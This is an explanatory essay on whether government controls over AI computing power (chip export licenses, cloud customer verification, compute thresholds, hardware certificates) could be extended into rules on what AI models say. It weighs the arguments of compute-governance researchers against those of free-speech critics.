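# Could Controls on AI Computing Power Be Used to Regulate What AI Models Say?

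## How access to computing power could come with rules on what a model says

Compute is the processing power of the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models. A large model needs so much of it, and so few firms supply it, that governments now treat compute as a means of controlling AI. Most controls so far concern who may have the chips and for what purpose. Some proposals would go further and make safety testing a condition of access. A government that can impose that condition could in principle impose others, including conditions on how a model answers political questions. Supporters and critics of compute controls disagree about how likely that is and what could prevent it.

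### Why large models depend on a few suppliers

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns a piece of text into a guess about what comes next. To train one, a developer runs text through it, measures how far each guess missed, and adjusts the parameters so that the next guess misses by less. A common estimate puts the work at six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, that comes to

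6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or FLOP.

An Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip though no longer the newest, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ of these operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 2,850 years to finish the job, while 20,000 wired together would need 52 days. Better methods get more out of each operation, but the leading developers have tended to use those gains to build larger models, and their demand for chips has kept growing.

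A few companies dominate the supply of computing power. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Many developers also rent their data centers from compute providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Because so many developers depend on so few suppliers, compute is a chokepoint, and whoever controls it can impose conditions. Chips suit this purpose because officials can count them and because, unlike a finished model, they can't simply be copied.

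Conditions on access to computing power give less control over models that already exist. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and someone who has downloaded a published model can run and alter it on a handful of chips. The conditions therefore mainly affect companies that train the largest models or serve millions of users.

### What a government can withhold

The chip export license is the most developed means of attaching conditions to access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, issued two rules in 2026 that show how detailed the terms can be. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) made it possible to license exports to China of the H200 and comparable chips, which BIS had until then presumed it would refuse. An exporter must certify that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will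 not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, that an independent American laboratory will test the chips, and that the recipient will screen its own customers. The exporter must also list remote users who are located in, or whose parent companies are located in, any of eight countries and territories, including China, Russia and Iran.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended export controls from shipping chips to using them remotely. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold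 at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips.

Customer verification and reporting rules place duties on the compute provider. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and to establish who owns the customer. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model that could aid cyberattacks. Willful violations could have brought up to 20 years in prison. The proposal had not become final by March 2025. It would have exempted American customers once the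 provider confirmed that they and their owners were American, so a rule of this design gives a government little control over its own country's developers.

A licensing regime would regulate models directly. Developers would need an authority's permission to train or release a covered model, which in American law raises the question of prior restraint, a government measure that blocks expression before it occurs. The United States has no such regime. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, on early government access to new models, expressly declines to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

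Governments could also set rules on what a model says when they grant computing time to researchers or buy AI models for their own use. The US National Science Foundation grants computing time through the National AI Research Resource, and US agencies already write terms on "ideological neutrality" into contracts for language models. A company that turns down a grant or a contract can still buy chips, but a company that loses its export license or its cloud account may have no other way to get computing power.

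### From identity to viewpoint

A content rule governs what a model may, must or must not say. A viewpoint rule is a content rule that favors or disfavors one side of a disputed question. *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, uses a city's noise ordinance to show how rules based on content differ from other rules. The city may limit how loud outdoor music is, but it may not apply the limit to only one genre. A cap on compute resembles the general volume limit, since an official can apply it without knowing what the model outputs.

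The distance between such a cap and a viewpoint rule is easier to judge with a text in hand. Suppose that a government licenses a data center operator to receive 20,000 chips, and that successive officials redraft one condition of the license:

1. Identity: *The operator shall establish who each customer is and who owns it, and shall refuse any customer on the restricted list.*
2. Amount of compute: *The operator shall report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train one model.*
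3. Safety duty: *The operator shall cut off such a customer unless its model has passed a test for giving help with biological weapons.*
4. Content rule: *The operator shall cut off such a customer unless its model has passed a test for spreading falsehoods about elections.*
5. Viewpoint rule: *The operator shall cut off such a customer unless its model has passed a test for describing the government's immigration policy as unjust.*

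The conditions in force in the United States resemble the first two drafts. The figure of 10²⁶ also comes from a real policy, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set it as a reporting threshold. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The safety duty brings the largest practical change, because an operator can't learn what a model writes from identity papers and usage meters. A safety test needs a set of prompts, someone to grade the answers, a pass mark, and the power to cut off a developer whose model fails. A government that has all of these needs only a new set of prompts to enforce a content rule with the same penalty.

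A rule about content may become a rule about viewpoint without being redrafted. A grader has to decide which statements about elections are false, and where the facts are disputed, that decision favors one side. A new government could also reverse the immigration condition by replacing "unjust" with "just" and leaving the rest of the license unchanged.

Writers on surveillance and regulation call this kind of drift function creep, meaning the use of a system beyond its original purpose. It can happen without anyone planning it. The US government introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to record workers' earnings, and the tax authority adopted it too in the 1960s because it already existed. But controls can also shrink. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and extended US export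 controls beyond hardware to some models' parameters. The next administration announced within months that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

### Three routes to a content rule

A legislature can write a content rule into law, but the process is slow and public. Opponents can read the text before the vote, and a developer can challenge the law in court afterwards. Even extending export controls to the cloud through legislation has been slow. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill would regulate who may use the chips, not what models say.

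An agency with discretion can move faster. BIS's November rule covers some of the same ground as the bill by attaching the license to the shipment of the chips. It took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterward, which US export law allows. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the Commerce Secretary can add to the list of countries that need a license after consulting one other senior official. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, says the Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers warrant more safeguards. The agency that issues a rule does not always draft it. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

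The 2024 cloud proposal left even more to be decided later. It would have applied to models that met technical conditions the Commerce Department would publish later in "interpretive rules". A good reason to leave such details for later is that a number Congress fixes in a statute can be out of date within a year or two. But this also lets officials change what a condition covers without another vote.

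An official reviewing a license application can apply pressure informally, without putting anything in writing, by letting the applicant know what would please the government. Much of current US safety policy relies on agreement instead of law. The June order depends on the companies' cooperation, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In September the president and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Both concern safety and security, and companies may have joined because they wanted the measures or hoped to avoid stricter ones. But the companies also need export licenses, contracts and support for new data centers from the same government, so it would be hard for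 an outsider to tell whether they agreed willingly.

### What governments require now

Neither of the two US chip rules of 2026 makes a model's political content a condition for a license. The November rule comes closest when it lists "weaponized disinformation", along with weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, among the threats that advanced models could support. That threat is part of the government's reason for the control, but applicants do not have to pass any test based on it. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software social media companies use to choose what each user sees. Those systems greatly influence what people read and watch, so the exemption counts against reading the rule as a speech measure.

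Published US rules may not show every condition, however, because export law keeps license applications confidential. A condition in one company's license could go unnoticed for some time. US rules also don't show what other governments do. China censors AI and requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but it does so through rules on the services, whatever chips they run on.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what compute controls could become. Some hold that a government can limit them to safety, because officials can check who is using compute, how much they use and whether a model has dangerous capabilities without taking a political position. Others expect officials to use the controls to regulate speech eventually, because the power to cut off a developer's compute will outlast the people who created it and their reasons for doing so. A third position is that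 a government may demand political neutrality in the models it buys or supports, even if it may not demand it of everyone who needs chips.

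## The case that compute controls can be confined to safety

The researchers who developed the case for regulating AI through compute were mostly worried about weapons, cyberattacks and accidents. They say little about speech, and much of that is in their warnings about misuse. But their proposals contain an argument that compute controls can be confined to safety. To keep track of the most powerful models, a regulator needs to know which companies are building them, how much compute those companies use and roughly what they use it for. A compute provider can supply all of that without reading anything a model writes.

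Three papers set out most of this argument, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, co-wrote all of them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks do for their own customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the general theory. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) then worked out what a provider could record, check and enforce for a regulator.

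### Why chips are easier to regulate than ideas

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs. Their reasons are that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few firms supply it.

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Amazon announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a site that size needs permits. An owner might still conceal a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building doesn't reveal which models run there.

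Whoever holds a chip can easily cut off someone else's use of it by unplugging it, but nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, for example, and failed. Renting out chips allows more precise control over who uses them. A government can't recall a chip after export, but Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a cloud company can restrict or end a customer's access at any stage.

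Chips are also easy to quantify, because they have known speeds and officials can count them. Few companies make them, and nearly as few rent them out. Three providers control two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025).

For speech, the most important comparison is between compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues write that civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit how far a government may control talent. Unlike counting chips, controlling AI through researchers and their papers would regulate speech from the start. But compute has this advantage only because it can be detected and measured. The ability to deny people access to chips and the small number of suppliers make a control effective for any purpose, including a political one.

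### A threshold that uses no fact about speech

Take a data center with 20,000 chips and the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP from the 2023 executive order. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then

20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

The provider already has most of these figures because it bills by the hour. A customer with 20,000 chips uses 480,000 chip-hours a day and would cross the threshold at about 69 million chip-hours. The calculation doesn't depend on the training text, so a developer using 20,000 chips would take the same number of days to reach the threshold whether it trained a model on parliamentary debates or chemistry papers.

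The provider may not know how efficiently the customer uses the chips, but it can calculate the earliest day the customer could reach the threshold. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 20,000 of them running nonstop could not reach the threshold before day 58. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would be about day 72 and day 116 in this example. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

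The threshold also exempts almost everyone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that buying 10²⁶ operations from a cloud company would have cost at least $100 million in 2024, more than almost any individual, university laboratory or start-up could afford. This protects people's freedom to build or adapt small models that express the views they choose. It does less to protect the public's access to different views, because the few companies above the threshold make the chatbots that most people use.

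The 2023 order also took account of the type of data a model was trained on. It set a second threshold, a thousand times lower than the first, at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a biological weapon. To apply that threshold, officials have to know what is in the training data, which can't be determined from chip-hours. Genetic sequences are very different from political opinion, but the drafters did add a rule about data to address a danger that a threshold based on size alone would miss.

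### What a provider can and cannot see

Heim and colleagues studied cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what providers know about their customers. The table simplifies their findings.

| Information | What it reveals | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
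| Number of chips rented and hours of use | The most compute the customer can have used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Whether the customer is training a model, running one or doing other work | Usually | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity of each chip's processor cores and memory | The same, in finer detail | Sometimes | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
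| Code and data, including training text, prompts and answers | What the model learns and says | Normally no | Encryption can hide it |

Identity checks would collect more detail than providers now record. Egan and Heim's list includes a company's directors and board members, the home address and nationality of each person who ultimately owns it, and a general statement of why it wants the compute. None of this information is about a model's views. Export cases also make the need for such checks fairly clear. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This came out only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. Tan predicted in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (May 2026) that a government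 intent on keeping the best AI from China would eventually have to restrict cloud access. Under the November rule on remote access, described in the previous section, whether a chip export needs a license depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters and how much compute they get.

Telling what kind of work a customer is doing is harder, but the methods are improving. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy in a research data set. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, since a false alarm could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The researchers put a probe on the power supply of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs.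 Their classifier used only power draw to distinguish training a model from running one and from other computing, with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The researchers then tried to disguise training as ordinary use in four ways. A version of the classifier hardened against such tricks caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises, even though its training data had not included the disguise being tested.

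Training was detectable mainly from the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters. That step occurs whatever the model is learning, so the result supports the claim that an inspector can recognize the kind of work without seeing its content. But the result comes from one chip measured with a high-speed probe, and a real cluster has thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that a building's ordinary power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence. Physical signals can also reveal more than an inspector set out to learn. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out the layout of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. The experiment revealed the model's design, but not any opinions it might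 express.

The large cloud providers, however, have deliberately limited how much of their customers' code and data they can see. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a Harvard law journal note, explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all encrypt customers' data and let customers restrict access to it. They also offer "confidential computing", in which the chip works on data inside a sealed area that the cloud company itself can't read. A government would first have to make the providers undo this protection before it could enforce a content rule by reading what customers' models write.

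But the protection covers only customers who rent machines and run their own software on them. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so it is both provider and developer and can see everything. Heim and colleagues treat such companies as a problem for oversight, because a firm has little reason to report itself, and they suggest direct inspections. An inspector inside a developer's data center could have much easier access to the training data than one who reads a cloud company's invoices.

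### Counting and judging

American law may also treat counting compute differently from judging models. Lu compares billing records to the telephone numbers a person dials. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect those numbers, because callers give them to the phone company. A customer's encrypted data is more like the conversation itself, and Lu thinks it would probably still be protected.

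Requiring a provider to report compels it to speak, which raises a First Amendment question. Courts are fairly lenient toward laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, and Lu expects them to accept reports of names, payments and amounts of compute. They might well be stricter if a provider had to say whether a customer's model could be used maliciously, since that is a judgment. These arguments concern the provider's rights and leave open whether a developer has its own free speech right in a model's output.

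The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers already went beyond measuring compute, since the duty to report depended partly on a judgment about what a model might be able to do. Lu notes that the proposal's examples of malicious activity included generating misinformation, and that it let the Commerce Secretary decide which models were capable of such activity. Egan and Heim also name misinformation, electoral interference and persuasive deepfakes among the risks that call for more oversight. Their scheme would measure only compute and identity, but some of their reasons for it concern what models say, and people disagree about whether those reasons count as safety concerns.

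### A certificate that the provider never has to understand

The argument so far depends on providers being able to see little, but a government could get around that by having an agency judge the models instead. Suppose the agency asks a chatbot a thousand political questions through its public website and gives the developer a certificate if it approves of the answers. A law could then bar providers from selling more than 10²⁶ operations to anyone without a certificate. The provider would look up the customer in a register, much as an employer checks a work permit, and would never see a prompt or an answer. The 145-day calculation would still not involve what the model says, but it would now determine which developers need political approval.

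The proponents themselves describe most of these mechanisms as tools for safety regulation. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could refuse to run an unlicensed model, and that developers could be required to show government approval before putting a model on the market. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring a developer to submit audit results before it gets the compute for a large deployment. They also sketch a digital certificate, stored on the chip, that a regulator would renew periodically. The regulator could change the rules remotely, and a chip with an expired certificate would slow down or stop. Egan and Heim call customer verification a "flexible foundation", because the same check could later enforce whatever safety commitments became law. That flexibility helps a safety regulator who doesn't yet know which tests will matter, but it would be just as useful to an official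 who wanted to impose a political test.

Cloud companies already help enforce some rules on content. Heim and colleagues cite as precedents for regulating through providers the laws that make them report images of child sexual abuse and those that may require them to restrict terrorist material. Both target material that is illegal or closely tied to violence, which is very different from a chatbot's view of immigration. But they show that a government can give a provider duties about content without abandoning its privacy rules altogether.

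Defenders of compute controls reply that a provider can easily close an account but, according to Heim and colleagues, can't currently block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer could therefore get a certificate for one model and then run another. Switching models would help a company that uses its model privately, but it would hardly help one with a public chatbot, because the agency could ask the chatbot the same questions again and revoke the certificate.

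Confidential computing might also remove the obstacle by letting a chip prove that it is running the approved model while keeping everything else secret. Sastry and colleagues hope that a regulator might one day need only a yes or no on whether a computation complied with the rules. That would greatly improve privacy, but the same secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the rules were about weapons or politics.

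A better reply is that the problem comes from requiring political certificates, not from controlling compute. A government with the legal power to demand these certificates could fine developers who lack them without involving a cloud company, much as China already regulates its chatbots directly. Heim and colleagues say the US government would need new legal authority to make cloud providers halt training or deployment. Customer verification could operate for years without that authority, and a law creating it could specify what the certificates may cover.

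This reply is right about verification and reporting, which give officials information but no new power over a model's answers. It is less convincing about enforcement. A developer fined after the fact can keep its model running while it appeals, but one that loses its compute may have to stop at once. The three companies that dominate the cloud would have their own reasons not to defy the government on the developer's behalf. Even if the idea for a political test comes from elsewhere, compute controls could make the test much harder to resist.

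### The proponents' own warnings

Sastry and colleagues call compute controls a "double-edged sword" that a government could use to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and they list the suppression of dissent among the historical results of centralized power. They also worry that compute providers could use their position for political ends, and compare them to social media platforms. They write in a footnote that providers did not seem to be doing this in 2024, "though perhaps they will in the future". The paper's 19 authors differed widely on which of the mechanisms they described, if any, would be desirable.

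They recommend that governments leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, collect as little private information as possible, review the thresholds at least once a year and write safeguards into law where they can. Their most relevant advice for speech is to use compute controls only where prevention is justified, as with a harm so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. A released pathogen fits that description, unlike an offensive or one-sided answer from a chatbot. The principle would exclude nearly every content rule if officials followed it, but nothing in the hardware would force them to.

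Proponents of compute controls worry most about those built into chips. Sastry and colleagues say that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, because attackers or officials could abuse it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is skeptical of compute governance, argues that a mechanism for inspecting computations on the chip would be at least a government-mandated security flaw, and at worst a back door for watching all AI computing on those chips. It accepts that compute rules can serve some narrower domestic aims but considers them unsuitable as a general system for governing AI within a country.

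Compute controls also have limits. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and some dangerous models may never need much. Safety training is easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed it from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. A content rule enforced through compute would have the same weakness, because someone who disliked the approved answers could retrain a downloadable model to give different ones. Few people would use the retrained version, though.

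Customers may also try to evade the controls, for instance by dividing a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult at the largest scale. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were set just above today's models, a developer training the next generation would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and keep all of them from noticing. Their proposed remedies include spot checks and letting providers share information about customers.

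Each remedy lets inspectors see a little more, and later research has continued in that direction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Heim also co-wrote, covers rules on models, data and code as well as large-scale compute. Its methods include checking data and code directly and rerunning parts of a computation. Rival states may well need such strong proof before they trust each other. But the 145-day threshold was so reassuring because it didn't show inspectors what went into a model, and a system that can verify this no longer offers that reassurance.

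The most specific proposals for preventing abuse come from work on controls between countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would let chips prove or enforce compliance with an agreement. It concedes that a worldwide regime would have "significant potential for abuse" and says that any agreement should cover only genuine threats to international security. Where chips need a license to operate, it suggests that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop working only if all of those states agreed to withhold theirs. This would help protect a country's data centers from being switched off by a rival. A company would get less protection from its own government, which could still order the data center's owner to shut the machines down.

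The same paper argues that a system used only for verification would add little to a government's power, because the chip's user would always know what it was proving and could refuse an illegal demand. That is a safeguard as long as the user can refuse and keep using the chips. If access depends on the proof, a developer that objects to a political test has to pass it or find computing power elsewhere.

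## The case that compute controls will be turned on speech

Free-speech critics of AI regulation expect most developers in that position to pass the test and keep quiet about it. Few of them write about chips, but their objections to licensing agencies, vague definitions of harm and legal "duties of care" also apply to compute controls.

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, has published a detailed legal version of the argument. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because the public has a right to receive information whatever its source, and because the developer exercises a right to editorial control when it picks training data and sets guardrails. His point about intermediaries applies most directly to compute. He draws on a 1959 Supreme Court case about a Los Angeles bookseller, in which the Court reasoned that if the law held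 a bookseller responsible for every book in his shop, he would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold applies the same reasoning to AI companies. It could also apply to cloud companies, since a provider held responsible for its customers' models would drop the risky ones.

Barthold thinks a duty of care for chatbots amounts to a duty to censor, but he accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. Identity checks and limits on the amount of compute look more like those rules than like rules on output, so his argument is compatible with much of the previous section's case.

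Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that a panic over AI could let a few people choose, in the name of safety, which ideas and questions everyone else may explore. FIRE's legislative counsel, John Coleman, raises a similar concern about the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots, in Blaze Media's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (2026). The bill would outlaw chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain kinds of content, and Coleman asks who would determine which ones do. The version introduced in 2025 applied those words to suicide, self-harm and violence. Few people want chatbots to promote any of these, but someone in government would still have to judge whether a chatbot had done so.

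Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, makes a different argument about licensing in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose AI model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore have to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow, supervised interface. The companies and officials with full access would gain a great and possibly irreversible advantage over everyone else. Howard is mainly concerned with power, and he would regulate how people use AI instead of who may develop it, but his argument also bears on speech because whoever supervises the interface decides which questions it answers.

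Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to build new technology and answer afterwards for any harm. In 2023 he criticized a Microsoft plan to license both powerful models and the data centers that run them, and predicted a battle over "computational control". Microsoft had summed up its plan as knowing one's cloud, customers and content. By "content" it meant labeling AI-generated material, which is far from a political test, but the slogan placed this labeling in the same compliance program as the checks on cloud and customers.

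### Five premises

Together these writers supply most of an argument that none of them sets out in full for compute:

1. Developers depend on a few suppliers of computing power.
2. Officials have wide discretion over who gets computing power and on what terms.
3. The rules name harms so vague that they can cover speech.
4. Developers comply early, before anyone orders them to, because they want to protect their supply.
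5. Elections replace the officials, and the new ones inherit the powers without sharing the old ones' purposes.

If all five hold, somebody will sooner or later use the controls against speech, even if the people who designed them never wanted that.

The premises about discretion and vague harms are about law, so readers can check them against the rules. They apply much better to the November 2026 rule on remote access, which uses case-by-case licensing and mentions "weaponized disinformation", than to a reporting threshold, which leaves officials almost no discretion. A critic may therefore be right about licensing but wrong about customer verification.

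The premises about few suppliers and early compliance concern incentives. Suppose that a chatbot company earns $100 million a month from a service that runs on rented chips. It has annoyed an official, and it sees a 5% chance that he will hold up its license and stop the service for two months. The expected loss is

0.05 × 2 × $100 million = $10 million.

If retraining the model to give blander answers about immigration costs $1 million, the company saves money by retraining, even if it is sure it would eventually win in court. A 1% chance of losing the license would justify the expense. The official does not have to ask for anything, and outsiders would see only a routine update.

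The example leaves out that users who dislike bland answers may go to a competitor, and that a company known for giving in may attract more demands. If the retraining drove away more than $9 million of business, the company would do better to resist. Early compliance is therefore most likely on subjects that officials care about a great deal and paying customers care about very little. These may well include political questions, because many businesses buy models to write software or answer customers' emails.

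The premise about elections is a claim about both history and probability. If each presidential term brings a 10% chance that someone uses compute controls against speech, the chance over five terms is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With a 2% chance per term, it is about 10%. The word "eventually" is too vague to distinguish these cases. The calculation also treats the terms as independent, but if one president gets away with it, another attempt becomes more likely.

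Barthold relies on the same premise when he asks readers of each party to imagine their opponents in charge. One president, he suggests, might require models to add diversity to pictures of Vikings, and another might require them to say that the 2020 election was stolen. Presidents Biden and Trump have already taken opposing positions, though neither made his view a condition of getting chips. In October 2023 Biden told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms, and in July 2025 Trump ordered them to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government.

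One objection is that officials can already threaten a company with tax audits, merger reviews or the loss of contracts, and few people would abolish all of these powers to protect speech. Thierer and other libertarians might reply that this is a good reason not to give officials another. The strength of that reply depends on how much leverage compute controls would add. Every large developer needs chips every day, whereas merger review gives officials leverage only over companies that want to merge.

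### What the House report documents and what it infers

The critics' evidence about recent American officials comes largely from Republicans in Congress. In December 2024, the staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published *Censorship's Next Frontier*. It presents the Biden administration's influence over AI companies as an attempt to control AI in order to suppress speech.

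The official acts behind that charge did happen, and most were public at the time. Biden's 2023 executive order directed agencies to advance equity and prevent algorithmic discrimination. The White House also obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, including one to research harmful bias. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded research on tools for detecting misinformation, and American officials discussed AI rules with foreign governments whose laws protect speech less.

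The report argues that these acts were coercive because companies facing new regulation could not treat an official request as truly voluntary. It also argues that words such as "bias" and "misinformation" would in practice mean conservative opinions. Both claims are plausible, but an order about discrimination in hiring software is weak evidence for either. None of these acts withheld chips or cloud services from a company because of what its model said.

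The executive order contains one closer link between compute and content. It required developers above the 10²⁶ threshold to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Its definition of red-teaming gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws testers look for. Using enough compute therefore triggered a duty to report on tests that could cover what a model said about race or sex. The order set no standard that models had to meet in these tests, and it did not threaten to cut off anyone's compute. But its definition brought a question about content into a compute rule, which is roughly how the critics expect compute controls to be extended to speech.

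The accused agencies deny the charge. When the same subcommittee criticized the NSF's grants in an earlier report, the foundation replied that it does not engage in censorship and has no role in content policies. The Biden administration described its work on algorithmic discrimination as enforcing civil rights, for instance when a landlord or employer uses software to screen applicants. Companies can also slant a model's output without any government involvement. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. Barthold treats this as Google's own editorial choice, which the company reversed after a public scandal.

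The committee kept looking for proof of coercion after the report came out. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 companies for their communications with the Biden administration about suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He wrote to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and to compute suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon. A company that receives such a letter from a chairman with subpoena power may conclude that the new majority is watching its content policies too.

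Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with bipartisan support to protect national security, but according to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the Biden administration turned it into a censorship agency. The document presents this as a warning to Congress as it considers new agencies for AI. CISA passed reports of election falsehoods to social media companies, which decided for themselves what to remove, and it denies ever having censored anyone. If the critics are right, CISA influenced speech without any power to license the companies it dealt with, and an agency that controlled access to chips would have more power over them.

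### Press licensing before 1695

Critics of licensing often cite the example of England, where governments once controlled the printing press much as modern ones might control compute. In 1557 the Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, a guild of London printers and booksellers, and largely confined printing to its members. A 1662 statute capped the number of master printers at 20, apart from the royal and university printers, and the number of type founders at four. Each master printer had to post a £300 bond as security against printing unlicensed books. Carpenters who built presses and smiths who forged their iron parts had to tell the Stationers who the customer was, an early form of customer verification.

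Separate officials licensed the texts. The Secretaries of State approved books on history and politics, senior judges approved law books, and bishops approved most of the rest. The Stationers helped search for illegal presses and in return kept a profitable monopoly. This supports the critics' premise about suppliers, since the printers with the most to lose helped the government enforce its controls.

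England's press licensing system is weaker evidence that safety rules turn into speech rules. English governments wanted to control content from the start, and the full title of the 1662 law refers to "seditious" and "treasonable" books. Controls on equipment made censorship easier but did not cause it. The law also had an expiry date, and Parliament let it lapse in 1695, when the House of Commons complained mostly about the monopoly, the searches and the harm to trade. London had its first daily newspaper within seven years, although governments continued to prosecute printers for seditious libel.

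The comparison between press licensing and compute controls fails at several points. A licenser read a finished manuscript, but a model keeps producing new answers, so a license for a model can only rest on a sample of them. A 17th-century author needed a press to reach thousands of readers quickly, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers today can say so online without training a model. An AI model, unlike a pamphlet, can also break into a computer network, so a government has a reason to control models that has nothing to do with opinion.

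Compute controls are also more worrying than press licensing because a large cluster of chips is much harder to hide than a printing press. A press could fit in a cellar, and secret presses kept working throughout the licensing period.

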